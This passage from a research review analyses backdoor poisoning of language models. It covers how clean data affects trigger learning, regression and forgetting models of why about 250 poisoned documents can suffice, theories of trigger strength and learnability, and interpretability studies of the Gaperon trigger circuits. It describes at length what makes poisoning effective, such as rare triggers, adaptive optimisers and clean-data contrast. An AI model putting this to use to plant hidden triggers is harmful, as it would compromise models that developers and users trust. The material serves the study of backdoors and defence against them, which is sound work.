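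The last row is the simplest case. Clarke and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled "7", together with correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. They tested whether the patch would also turn a 5, 6, 8 or 9 into a "7", although these digits had never carried it in training. It usually did not, but when they added 9,000 ordinary digits from 0 to 4 with correct labels, it did so 61 per cent of the time. The backdoor grew stronger even though the number of steps was fixed, which meant the network trained on each poisoned digit about 8 times instead of 38.

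Removing the names from all the lists, poisoned and clean, reduced German answers to zero in all nine settings that Clarke and colleagues tried, including some where the rate had exceeded 90 per cent. The poisoned examples must therefore contain a feature that the clean ones lack. The clean examples must also resemble the poisoned ones in other respects. General questions and answers had no effect when they replaced clean lists or clean bird names. In the digit experiment, adding more 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead of ordinary digits from 0 to 4 lowered the rate to 6 per cent.

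The clean answers need not come from the model. When random integers replaced the model-written clean lists, a 4-billion-parameter model answered in German 38 to 46 per cent of the time at its best. The rate was 88 to 98 per cent with model-written lists and zero with poison alone. The larger model showed no consistent gain from random integers, so the quality of the match probably matters too.

### A regression model of contrast

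Clarke and colleagues explain these results with ridge regression, which fits a straight-line relationship while penalising large coefficients. Every poisoned example contains two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name), so the poisoned data cannot show which one goes with the trait, and the model has to attribute the trait partly to each.

Let T be the amount of the trait that the model credits to the task and G the amount it credits to the trigger, on a scale where the poisoned examples show a trait of 1 and the clean ones show 0. There are n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. Fitting the data means making this sum as small as possible:

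n_p(1 − T − G)² + q·n_c·T² + a·T² + c·G²

The first term is the error on poisoned examples, which contain both features. The second is the error on clean examples, where any credit given to the task wrongly predicts the trait. The last two terms are penalties that keep the model close to where it started. The penalties have the same effect as adding *a* imaginary examples that contain only the task and *c* imaginary examples that contain only the trigger, none of which show the trait.

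Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c. The format of the prompt and answer affects the model's internal state far more than one name does, so attaching the trait to the task takes a much smaller change in a coefficient than attaching it to the name.

At the minimum, a small change in T or G makes no difference to the sum. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives:

n_p(1 − T − G) = (a + q·n_c)·T

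n_p(1 − T − G) = c·G

The left-hand sides are identical, so T = c·G/(a + q·n_c). The second equation also gives 1 − T − G = c·G/n_p, which is the part of the trait that the model fails to fit. Adding this part to T and G must give 1:

G·[1 + c/(a + q·n_c) + c/n_p] = 1

The test questions contain the name but not the task, so only G shows up in the answers. Writing L for this share gives the formula that Clarke and colleagues report:

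L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

They illustrate it with a = 50 and c = 1,500. For 5,000 poisoned examples and a perfect match (q = 1), the credit divides as follows.

| Clean examples | Credited to the task (T) | Credited to the trigger (L) | Not fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| 20,000 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.23 |

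Without clean data, the model fits the poisoned examples almost perfectly, but it links the trait almost entirely to the task, which the test questions can't reveal. That link raises the loss on clean examples, which contain the task without the trait, so adding them leads the model to link the trait to the trigger instead. The fit to the poisoned examples gets worse as the backdoor gets stronger, so a low loss on them would be a poor sign of a working backdoor here.

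The formula also implies a minimum number of poisoned examples. L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p) however much clean data there is, so L stays low when n_p is small. Clarke and colleagues tested this with 100,000 clean lists.

| Poisoned lists | L by the formula | German answers in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.21 | 0% |
| 500 | 0.25 | 18% |
| 650 | 0.30 | 33% |
| 1,500 | 0.50 | 70% |
| 5,000 | 0.76 | 72% |

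The observed rate rises much more steeply than L at first. This isn't a serious problem, because a reply switches to German only when the push is strong enough, and similar thresholds make other dose-response curves steep. The constants are illustrative, so only the general shape is worth comparing. The minimum of about 500 applies to one model and a batch size of 128, and the 4-billion-parameter model needed a few thousand.

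### Evidence for and against the regression model

Measurements inside the network broadly support the account. Clarke and colleagues found the direction in which the model's internal state moves when a system prompt tells it to answer in German. They then measured how far fine-tuning had moved the state along that direction on ordinary questions. In a model trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, the shift was 100 units with the trigger name and 51 with other names, too little to change the answers. In a model trained on 5,000 of those lists and 100,000 clean ones, the shift was 600 units with the trigger name. With other names, the state still moved, but nearly at right angles to the German direction.

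This is also fairly strong evidence for the reuse account. The training data contained no German, so the model must have drawn on an existing ability to produce the payload. The trigger caused a shift mostly along the same direction as an ordinary instruction to speak German (cosine similarity 0.85). Training seems to have connected a name to an existing mechanism for switching to German. However, the comparison included only two models.

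The formula fails in several cases. Without clean data, it caps L at a/(a + c), or about 0.03, however much poison is used. Yet the 4-billion-parameter model learned the backdoor from poisoned lists alone once it had enough of them. When given the trigger name, it answered in German 10 to 30 per cent of the time after training on 50,000 lists and 100 per cent after 200,000. It never answered in German without the name. The larger model also learned the backdoor from 30,000 poisoned lists alone when Clarke and colleagues added the name to the prompts after the lists had been written. The formula does not distinguish that case from the main one.

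It also appears to overestimate the best poisoned share. For a fixed total, L is highest when the share is √q/(1 + √q), which is one half if the clean task matches the poisoned one perfectly (q = 1). The observed peaks at 30 and 35 per cent would require a q of about 0.2 to 0.3, which seems low given that the clean and poisoned prompts came from the same templates. With so few runs, the gap may be noise.

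The optimiser also matters, but the regression omits it. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves every parameter in proportion to its gradient, the smaller model never learned to answer in German at any of three learning rates. With an adaptive optimiser and the same data, its best rates of German answers were 88 to 98 per cent. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a likely reason in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the gradients from such data contain a small but consistent component in the direction of the hidden trait, which adaptive optimisers amplify and plain SGD does not. They call this evidence preliminary. In the bird-name experiment, SGD did transmit some of the persona, but about equally with and without the trigger, so the optimiser may also affect which feature the model links to the behaviour. The SGD runs may simply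 have trained too little.

### When clean data is neutral, weakening or necessary

Contrast in the training data teaches a model which feature to condition on. The digit experiment shows this most clearly. Before Clarke and colleagues added clean digits to the training data, the network labelled 84 per cent of unpatched digits from 0 to 4 as "7". Adding the clean digits made the network attach the payload to the patch instead of to the digits themselves. This removed the payload from unpatched images of 0 to 4 and spread it to patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9.

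Whether a backdoor needs clean data therefore depends partly on the test inputs. If they resemble the poisoned task, a model trained only on poisoned data will often produce the payload with or without the trigger. Attack success is then high, and clean data is needed only for clean accuracy. Pallakonda and colleagues saw a version of this when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones and the harmful action spread to untriggered requests. If the test inputs have little in common with the poisoned task, as with number lists and everyday questions, a model that has linked the payload to the task instead of the trigger will not produce it on those inputs, so attack success itself depends on the contrast between poisoned and clean examples.

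Extra clean data makes no difference when the training set already provides enough contrast, or when the extra data adds none. Both conditions probably apply to the constant-number results of Souly and colleagues. In Llama, the matching refusals supplied the contrast, and the extra harmless chat added none. In Pythia, the ordinary text within each poisoned sequence supplied it. In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, even the smallest set held hundreds of English answers to similar questions, and more of them added little. Their poisoned examples also showed the payload openly, so the model did not have to infer it from a weak signal.

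Clean data weakens a payload when no trigger separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones. Clarke and colleagues show this with 1,500 examples of risky financial advice. Without a trigger, training on the advice alone made 19 to 25 per cent of the model's answers to general questions harmful. Adding 30,000 clean examples cut this to 3 to 6 per cent, about the level of the untrained model. When the poisoned examples carried a trigger, the same clean data left the harmful rate at 49 to 54 per cent on triggered questions and 3 to 5 per cent on others. In terms of the regression, clean data always reduces T, and the trait disappears if there is no trigger to account for the harmful answers instead.

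Clean data can also weaken a backdoor with a trigger when the poison is faint and too thinly spread. With 500 poisoned lists, two runs with 25,000 clean lists reached 10 and 24 per cent German answers, and two runs with 200,000 reached 0 and 2 per cent. The formula cannot predict this decline, because L only rises as clean data grows. It treats the training set as a whole, whereas a real model is trained on the examples batch by batch and can lose a weak signal in between. For the same reason, the formula does not cover clean data added after the poisoning stops, which can also weaken a backdoor.

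## Mathematical models of why a few poisoned examples suffice

For the same number of poisoned documents to work in small and large training runs, clean training can undo only a little of the backdoor, as a simple calculation illustrates.

Suppose that each gradient step on a poisoned document raises the log-odds of the payload on triggered inputs by g, and that each clean step keeps a fraction r of the gain built up so far. If m clean steps separate one poisoned document from the next, a fraction q = r^m survives each gap. After N poisoned documents, the total gain is:

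g(1 + q + q² + … + q^(N−1)) = g(1 − q^N)/(1 − q)

If clean steps remove nothing, q is 1 and the total is simply gN. Otherwise the total can never exceed g/(1 − q), however many documents the attacker adds at that spacing. Suppose also that the backdoor works once the gain reaches 150g, since the backdoors in the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues began to work after very roughly 150 documents. The number needed is then:

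N = ln(1 − 150(1 − q)) / ln q

The table applies this formula to the smallest and largest models, using the average gaps between their 250 poisoned documents.

| Lost per 48 million tokens | Needed in the smallest model | Lost per 1.04 billion tokens | Needed in the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| 0.01% | 151 | 0.22% | 181 |
| 0.02% | 152 | 0.43% | 241 |
| 0.05% | 156 | 1.1% | No number is enough |

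In the largest model, 250 documents would be enough only if clean training removed at most about 0.45 per cent of the gain per gap. If that model gained 50 per cent more from each document, the limit would only double, to about 0.9 per cent.

A rare trigger could be lost this slowly because a weight's gradient is its input signal multiplied by the error at its output, so the weights that detect the trigger get no gradient from clean text that sends them no signal. The backdoor could still erode because later components that process the trigger's signal also process clean text and keep changing. Weight decay, which many training programs apply, could also erode it by shrinking every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, both common values, an unused weight would halve in about 23,000 steps.

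### How quickly models forget facts

Research on how models learn facts has measured a rate of forgetting that can be compared with the one in the illustration. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model family, and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times, once every 100 steps (about 420 million tokens). They tracked the log-probability of the correct endings of sentences about these subjects.

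Each exposure raised the log-probability within a few steps, after which it declined until the next exposure. The first exposure added the most and later ones added roughly equal amounts, which supports the assumption of a constant g. The gain per exposure was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter model, but it did not grow as pretraining progressed. The Pythia backdoor likewise formed no faster in later checkpoints than in earlier ones.

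The gain declined much faster than the illustration allows. In the 7-billion-parameter model, roughly a quarter of it disappeared with every tenfold increase in steps since the last exposure. Chang and colleagues extrapolate that the whole gain would typically be gone after about 100 billion tokens. By the same fit, about half would be gone after a billion tokens, a hundred times the loss the illustration allows.

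This forgetting slows down over time, so a constant r does not describe it well, but a calculation with the fitted curve gives a similar answer. If each poisoned document's contribution faded separately along that curve, 250 documents would have the combined effect of about 86 fresh ones in the smallest model and about 12 in the largest. The backdoors should then have differed greatly in strength, but they did not. So either the association between trigger and payload fades far more slowly than a fact does, or larger models gain far more from each document.

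The extrapolation is uncertain because the researchers followed the decline for only 1,500 steps, or about 6 billion tokens. It also depends heavily on batch size. With batches a sixteenth of the size, the extrapolated point of complete loss fell to between 2 and 9 billion tokens. Much of that drop comes from counting in tokens, since smaller batches mean more steps per token. Counted in steps, the middle checkpoint would completely lose the ability to repeat the text exactly after about 25,000 steps with large batches and 11,000 with small ones. Developers often use larger batches for larger models, so the number of clean steps between poisoned documents may grow more slowly than the number of clean tokens.

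Other experiments also found that memory of widely spaced text fades. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, trained a 100-million-parameter model on 500 billion tokens without repetition, then compared its loss on passages it had seen more or less recently with its loss on unseen text. Most of the advantage from having seen a passage disappeared between 1 and 5 billion tokens later, equally fast in checkpoints from 20 to 500 billion tokens. Wei and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and inserted the test passages only during certain parts of training. A model that saw the passages only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training, while one that saw them only in the last quarter had memorised more than a model that saw them throughout.

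However, a model that cannot recall something may still retain much of it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a model that learned a series of facts from repeated statements. Facts it could no longer answer questions about kept about 69 per cent of the log-probability they had gained. When it failed, it usually gave the newest fact instead of the right one. This suggests that later facts had mostly outcompeted the old ones without erasing them. A backdoor with a unique trigger would face little such competition, because no later document links the same phrase to anything else.

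Some forgetting may also stop before it is complete. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) reports that memory of a special batch of text falls to a baseline, which is higher in larger models. If 60 per cent of each gain were permanent, the number of documents needed in the illustration would rise from 150 to at most 250, however far apart they were spaced. The number needed could therefore stay nearly constant even if the early loss were fast. Frequency is unlikely to be the only influence, since *LMEnt* (2025) reports that frequency alone does not determine whether a model learns or forgets a fact.

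### A neuron that learns to detect the trigger

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, offer a different explanation, based on how networks learn features. They study a classifier so simple that they can calculate its backdoor exactly. Its inputs are points in space, which form three clusters with the same random spread:

| Cluster | Centre | Label | Share of the data |
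|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, source class | μ | +1 | (1 − p)/2 |
| Clean, target class | −μ | −1 | 1/2 |
| Poisoned | μ + αv | −1 | p/2 |

The attacker poisons a fraction p of the points in the source class, moving each one a distance α (the trigger strength) in the trigger direction v and giving it the target label.

The model is a single neuron with a linear part and a quadratic part:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

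The sign of f(x) determines the class. The quadratic part squares the input's component along a direction u. Training fits w, β and c by minimising the average squared difference between f(x) and the label.

Seddik and Seddik compare a model with frozen features to one with learned features. The frozen model has only a linear part, since a quadratic part with a random u would add little. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the trigger. For the model with learned features, they assume that u points along the trigger. This idealisation is reasonable. When they let gradient descent choose u, its alignment with the trigger was 0.95 for a fairly weak trigger and 0.64 for one four times stronger, where 1 is perfect.

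The two cases need different trigger strengths when poison is rare. In the frozen case, training gives the trigger direction a weight proportional to pα, because the weight grows with both the share of poisoned points, p, and the distance the trigger moves them, α. The trigger also moves a test point by α, so the push towards the target class is proportional to pα². To keep this push constant as p falls, α must grow as p^(−1/2).

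In the learned case, training makes β proportional to pα². The squared distance of a triggered point adds another factor of α², so the push is proportional to pα⁴ and α only needs to grow as p^(−1/4). If p falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be 10 times stronger in the frozen case but only 3.2 times stronger in the learned case.

When p is small and the trigger is perpendicular to the difference between the classes, one formula covers both cases:

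ASR = Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) × E/(4 + E))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and S is the distance of each class centre from the midpoint, measured in units of the random spread. If A is the trigger's strength in the same units, E is 2pA² with frozen features and pA⁴ with learned ones. For S = 1.5, which gives a clean accuracy of 93 per cent, the formula implies these trigger strengths for 90 per cent attack success:

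| Poison fraction p | Strength needed, frozen | Strength needed, learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.05% | 112 | 12.6 |

In simulations with p between 1 and 36 per cent, the required trigger strength closely followed the predicted exponents. Some simulated clusters had centres and spreads estimated from pairs of image classes, such as handwritten 3s and 8s. An ordinary neural network also needed a weaker trigger when its features could change during training. The poison fraction for the largest pretrained model was thousands of times lower than in any of these experiments.

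In the theory, β is exactly zero without poison, so the poisoned points alone create the quadratic detector. However, the payload is only a label, so the theory cannot show whether a language model reuses an existing route to its output or builds a new one.

### Why this does not explain the constant number

Seddik and Seddik's result does not fully explain why the number of poisoned documents needed stays the same as the corpus grows, though they present it as a possible reason. If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the data grows 20-fold, the poisoned fraction p falls 20-fold. In the model, the trigger must then be 4.5 times stronger with frozen features and 2.1 times stronger with learned ones. The pretraining experiments, however, did not use stronger triggers for the larger corpora.

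With a fixed trigger, learning the features does not change how success depends on the poison fraction, because E is proportional to p whether the features are frozen or learned. In both cases, a 20-fold dilution would cut an attack's success rate from 90 to 16 per cent, and the attacker would need 20 times as many poisoned examples to restore the original rate.

Learned features do help when the trigger is much stronger than necessary. If it is five times as strong as it needs to be, p can fall by a factor of 25 with frozen features and 625 with learned ones before the attack weakens below its target. A rare phrase might well be that strong. But such a large margin would also protect an attack that used fewer documents, and Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents failed where 250 succeeded. In the smallest model, those 100 documents were about 0.0014 per cent of the training text,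 almost nine times the fraction that was enough in the largest model.

A larger model might represent the same phrase more distinctly, which would effectively make the trigger stronger. This explanation is worth considering because, with learned features, a 2.1-fold increase in strength would offset the entire 20-fold dilution. But it cannot explain why a fourfold change in clean data made no visible difference to the 600-million-parameter model, since the model's size did not change.

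The theory also describes the final optimum on unlimited data and does not include the number of examples or the order in which the model sees them. A language model that passes once through its corpus may stop far from that optimum. Where it stops depends on how much each poisoned document changed its weights and how much later training steps reversed those changes. Seddik and Seddik leave training on finite samples to future work.

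### Why the rarity of the trigger matters

The assumption that makes the poison fraction so important is that clean points vary along the trigger direction. A smaller illustration shows why. Let one weight w connect a trigger feature to the payload. The feature has the value α in each of N poisoned examples, and a typical size of s in each of n clean ones, where it should have no effect. A penalty k keeps w near its starting value of zero. Training minimises:

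N(1 − αw)² + n·s²·w² + k·w²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the strength of the backdoor on a triggered input:

αw = Nα² / (Nα² + n·s² + k)

This reaches one half when N = (n·s² + k)/α². If the feature varies noticeably in clean data, n·s² outweighs k, so the required N grows in proportion to n and the required α follows the frozen law of p^(−1/2). Squaring the feature replaces α with α² and s with something proportional to s², so the required α scales as p^(−1/4) instead. If the feature is always zero in clean data, the required N is k/α², which does not depend on n. The ridge-regression model of Clarke and colleagues behaves this way too, because its clean examples never contain the trigger.

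The condition is strict but can be met. If clean text is counted in pieces as long as the poisoned documents, the largest pretraining corpus has about 155 million pieces. With α = 1 and k = 150, s² must then be less than about 0.00000065 for the required number to stay below 250. A detector that fired fully on one clean document in 1.5 million, and not at all on the rest, would just meet that limit. A single common word appears too often to meet it, but a phrase that ordinary text never contains could.

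This illustration also explains the retention fraction r. In gradient descent, a clean example shrinks w by an amount proportional to s², so clean steps preserve the backdoor when the detector does not respond to clean text. Learning better features can therefore help preserve the backdoor by making the detector more selective. A squared feature separates the trigger from small random variation better than a linear one. By the same reasoning, a detector that responded to the fourth power of the distance would need a trigger only 1.45 times stronger after a 20-fold dilution. Deep networks can build very selective detectors, but nobody has shown that backdoored language models become selective enough for a constant number of poisoned documents to suffice. A direct test would compare a rare trigger phrase with a fairly common one as the corpus grows, since only the common one should need more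 poisoned documents.

### When a stronger trigger in training weakens the attack

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) supports the point about variation with a theory built on different assumptions. It studies linear classifiers with a penalty on large weights. The data again form bell-shaped clusters, but the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of examples, so random noise in the training set never averages out. The trigger is perpendicular to the difference between the classes. Its strength is fixed at test time, as with a sticker of a given size on a road sign, but the attacker can choose any strength α for the training examples.

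With a squared loss, the weight that the model gives to the trigger direction is approximately:

h(α) = aα/(b + cα²)

The constants a and c are roughly proportional to the poison fraction p when p is small, and b does not depend on p. As the training trigger strength α increases, the weight rises, peaks at α = √(b/c), and then falls. A weak trigger has little effect on the model during training. A very strong one lets the model fit the poisoned examples with a tiny weight, so the model barely responds to the weaker trigger used at test time. As poison becomes rarer, the best training strength grows as p^(−1/2) and the peak weight shrinks as p^(1/2), so this theory does not predict a constant number of poisoned examples either.

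Flynn and colleagues saw the same peak in ResNet-18, a standard deep image classifier, when they poisoned 5 per cent of its training data. The peak does not contradict Seddik and Seddik, who use the same trigger strength in training and testing. Text triggers are usually closer to that case, because the prompt contains the same phrase as the poisoned documents.

The result most relevant to language models is that a trigger of a given strength works best in the direction where clean data vary least, because clean examples do the least to counteract it there. Seddik and Seddik's formulas imply the same, although they state the opposite in their text. By their definition, a trigger in a direction with random spread s has an effective strength of α/s, so less variation makes the attack easier.

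### A backdoor must be learnable from examples

These theories all assume a simple trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks which trigger rules poisoning can install, from "contains this phrase" to a secret code. Kaneko assumes that the rule affects training only through the labels that mark each example as triggered or not. Kaneko also assumes that the training and test inputs come from the same distribution, that the attacker can't tamper with the weights or the random numbers used in training, and that training finishes in a reasonable time. The attack succeeds only if the model produces the payload on triggered inputs and not on others.

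Poisoning can efficiently install a rule only if some efficient method can learn that rule from examples. The proof is that training a model on the labelled examples and checking whether a new input produces the payload is such a method, with the same error rates as the backdoor. A defender with as many labelled examples could therefore run the same training to recover any rule that poisoning can install.

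This limits which backdoors are possible but doesn't predict that a few examples will suffice. However, Kaneko uses a standard bound from learning theory that is relevant to the constant number of poisoned examples. Under this bound, a learner needs at most about D × ln(1/ε)/ε labelled examples to reach an error rate of ε, where D measures how many different rules the model can represent. If a fraction p of inputs contain the trigger, an overall error of at most 0.1p ensures that the model misses at most a tenth of them. Multiplying the total number of examples by p gives the number of triggered examples, about 10 × D × ln(10/p). From the poison fraction of the smallest pretrained model to that of the largest, this number grows by only about 25 per cent, although the amount of data grows 22-fold.

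Like the regression illustration, the bound suggests a nearly constant number of poisoned examples because it assumes that the model can represent the trigger rule exactly, so no clean example conflicts with the rule. But it is a weak explanation of the experiments, because it applies to a learner that fits all its data closely and D is enormous for a language model. D also grows with the number of parameters, so the bound suggests a near-constant number only for a model of fixed size and doesn't settle how the number compares between model sizes.

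Kaneko tested the argument by fine-tuning four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the simple rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and divided the sum by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. The table shows the average of attack success and clean accuracy on new lists. Chance is 50 per cent.

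| Triggered lists in training | Simple rule | Hard rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–52% | 49–51% |
| 100 | 53–62% | 48–51% |
| 1,000 | 68–83% | 49–52% |
| 10,000 | 86–94% | 50–51% |

With the hard rule, the models still scored 82 to 87 per cent on the lists they had trained on, so they had memorised many of those lists without learning what made a list a trigger. Success on the training examples is therefore poor evidence that a model has formed a trigger detector.

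Ten triggered and ten untriggered lists would almost always identify the secret position by elimination, and a few hundred lists would in principle determine all 16 weights. Yet gradient descent needed thousands of examples for the simple rule and never found the hard one, so lack of information does not explain these results. The number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs thus depends heavily on how easily training can find the trigger rule. In another of Kaneko's experiments, the trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt, and the number of examples needed rose with the number of strings.

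## What the finished circuits show about how they were built

The mathematical models reduce a backdoor to a single weight or neuron, so they cannot show which parts of a language model implement the backdoor. Researchers look for those parts in finished models, mostly with activation patching. They run the model on a triggered prompt and record the output of one component, such as an attention head. They then run the model on a matching prompt without the real trigger, replacing that component's output with the recorded one. If the model's output shifts towards the payload, the component carries information about the trigger that later components use.

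The most detailed results come from Gaperon, a family of mainly English and French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted two harmless triggers, each three Latin words long, in the pretraining data. One switches the model from English to French and the other from English to German.

### Heads shared by a trigger and a language

Lasnier and colleagues ranked Gaperon's attention heads in two ways. To find the heads that matter for a trigger, they patched from prompts with the real trigger into prompts with a fake one, also in Latin and of the same length. To find those that matter for ordinary French or German, they left out the triggers and patched from prompts in that language into English ones. In both cases they measured how much patching each head raised the probability of the first token of a continuation in the target language, and kept the top ten heads.

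They compared the two lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten that share n heads have an index of n/(20 − n). Across the three models and two languages, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared three to six of their ten heads. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they shared five for French and six for German. That model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about a tenth of a head on average.

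The overlap is far above chance, but four to seven of the ten trigger heads are not on the language list. The overlap between ordinary languages is a fairer baseline than chance. In the same model, the lists for different languages shared five to eight heads. The French trigger therefore shares about as many heads with ordinary French as the two least similar languages share with each other.

The ranking also favours heads near the output. The three heads that stood out in both French rankings for this model are in layers 27 and 30 (the layers run from 0 to 31). A head that directly raises the scores of French words has a large effect by itself, whereas recognising a nine-token trigger may be spread over many heads that each have a small effect. Lasnier and colleagues patched whole layers instead of single heads and found that the models put the trigger together between 7.5 and 25 per cent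 of the way through their layers, a stage about which the three shared heads provide little information.

A shared head may not have the same effect on triggered text as on ordinary text in the same language. Lasnier and colleagues compared the average output of the most strongly shared head on the two kinds of text and found cosine similarities from 0.13 to 0.80. At 0.80 the head adds nearly the same thing to the residual stream for both, while at 0.13 the two outputs have little in common. Disabling the shared heads made German continuations harder to predict with and without the trigger, which is good evidence that the heads are used in both cases. For French, disabling them had no significant effect in the two larger models, perhaps because Gaperon was trained on so much French that it defaults to French easily.

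It is also hard to infer from these results how the circuits developed. Gaperon was exposed to its triggers during pretraining, while it was also learning French and German. The shared heads could have processed French first and begun responding to the trigger later, or they could have developed both functions together. The lists of heads in the finished model would look the same in either case.

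### A signal that tests for French do not detect

Kulumba and colleagues traced how the 8-billion-parameter model processes the French trigger. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last position of the prompt. No head in these layers contributes more than about 3 per cent of the total effect, and the ten strongest together contribute 20 to 25 per cent.

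The assembled signal then stays at the last position. When Kulumba and colleagues corrupted that position at any one of the layers they tested, the trigger lost about 95 per cent or more of its effect, even though the states at the other trigger tokens were intact. Later layers evidently do not gather the trigger again from those tokens, though in principle they could. Training seems to have built only one way of collecting the trigger.

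To see what form the signal takes, Kulumba and colleagues trained a simple classifier at each layer to tell ordinary French from ordinary English. On triggered prompts, the classifiers gave French a probability near zero through most of the middle and later layers, and close to 1 at the last layer. The signal was present throughout, since corrupting it removed the backdoor, but it was represented differently from ordinary French.

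Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's natural French direction, which is a stronger claim than their measurements support. They computed the French direction at each layer by averaging the differences between paired French and English sentences, and it was stable only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the trigger signal is best hidden, the differences varied too much between pairs to define a clear direction. Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the corruption experiments instead.

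The MLP in the final layer accounts for about 62 per cent of the trigger's effect on the output, and it also handles ordinary French. The attention heads of layer 17 contribute the next largest share, 22 per cent, but this varies widely between prompts. Attention in layers 27 and 30 did not stand out in this study, although the heads that Lasnier and colleagues found in the same model are in those layers. The studies used different replacement prompts and measures, which could explain the mismatch. Both find that the trigger and ordinary French share components late in the model, but they agree less on where.

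The errors that the French trigger tolerates give a better clue to how the detector formed. Five of the six orders of the three words, including the correct one, switch the model to French at least 96 per cent of the time, and the full reversal does so 70 per cent of the time. If the nine tokens are scrambled across the words, the model prefers French in only 12 per cent of prompts. The poisoned documents always had the words in one order, but presumably no clean document had them in another, so nothing in training penalised a detector that ignored word order. A language model does need the order of tokens within a word, because it must assemble tokens into words for all text. The detector may therefore also consist partly of existing components, with training adding only the step that combines three unusual words.

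### Separate features for detecting, carrying and producing

Antoun and colleagues analyzed the same models' internal states with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an internal state as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a dictionary of many thousands. The experimenter can remove a feature from the sum, or add one while the model processes an unrelated prompt, and see how this affects the output.

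At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream each contained a near-perfect trigger detector, but only the residual-stream features gave useful control over the output language. Adding one of them to untriggered English prompts produced French 89 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for the best attention or MLP feature. Removing the selected residual features cut the French trigger's success rate from 82 to 3 per cent, and the German trigger's from 92 per cent to zero. By the final layer, the best French feature only reflected the language already determined, and removing the selected features there did not weaken the trigger.

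Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text from which they had removed every trigger, so the autoencoders could learn only features of ordinary text. At layer 15, one of these features switched the output for untriggered prompts to French 91 per cent of the time, and another switched it to German 93 per cent of the time. The model thus has features that switch its output to each language and can be found without triggered text, so a backdoor needs only to activate existing features like these.

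The trigger's own signal at layer 15 seems to differ from ordinary language features. When Antoun and colleagues replaced the model's state with the version rebuilt from the ordinary dictionary, the French trigger worked only 16 per cent of the time and the German trigger never did. At layer 26, the best runs reached 75 per cent success for French and 92 per cent for German. We would expect this if the signal starts in a form of its own and becomes more like ordinary language features as it nears the output. However, sparse autoencoders always lose some information and these figures come from selected runs, so the low success rates at layer 15 could partly reflect a poor reconstruction.

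The two triggers also share some detection features in the 8-billion-parameter model. In 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared, it had features that detected both the French and the German trigger, although the two phrases have no words in common. The 1-billion-parameter model had no such layers. The larger model may have first learned something like a general detector for unusual Latin phrases and then separated the two cases, or it may have built a detector for one trigger and then extended it to the other, and the finished features are consistent with both explanations.

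Together, the three Gaperon studies suggest that the backdoor combines a new detector, a new signal that carries the detector's result through the middle layers, and an output stage that the model already used for ordinary language. The reused stage is the largest part, since writing fluent French takes far more of the model than recognising three words and passing on the result.

A language switch is also the payload most likely to reuse existing circuitry, because every multilingual model must have some way of selecting a language. A harmful payload might reuse the circuitry that normally determines whether a model complies or refuses, but researchers cannot test this with the Gaperon models.

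### Freezing parts of the model during training

Patching shows which components a finished backdoor uses. To learn which components training has to change, an experimenter can freeze the weights of some components while training the rest of the model on poisoned data. Lamparth and Reuel did this in 2023 with tiny versions of GPT-2 that had three layers and 338,000 parameters. The models had learned to follow positive words with positive words and negative words with negative words. They then learned from the poisoned data to switch from positive to negative after a trigger word.

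The models still learned a backdoor with every MLP frozen, but training took 50 per cent longer and the backdoor was 60 per cent weaker, measured by the share of negative words among the ten most likely next words. Runs that trained the MLPs produced the best backdoors, especially those that trained only the first MLP and the embeddings, the vectors that represent each word as it enters the model.

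That last result is the most direct evidence for reuse in any of these experiments. Training could alter only how the model represented and first processed the trigger word, so any new pathway had to form there. All the attention heads and the later MLPs were unchanged, and they turned the altered signal into negative words. However, the result comes from an artificial language without grammar, where switching to negative words is about as simple as a payload can be.

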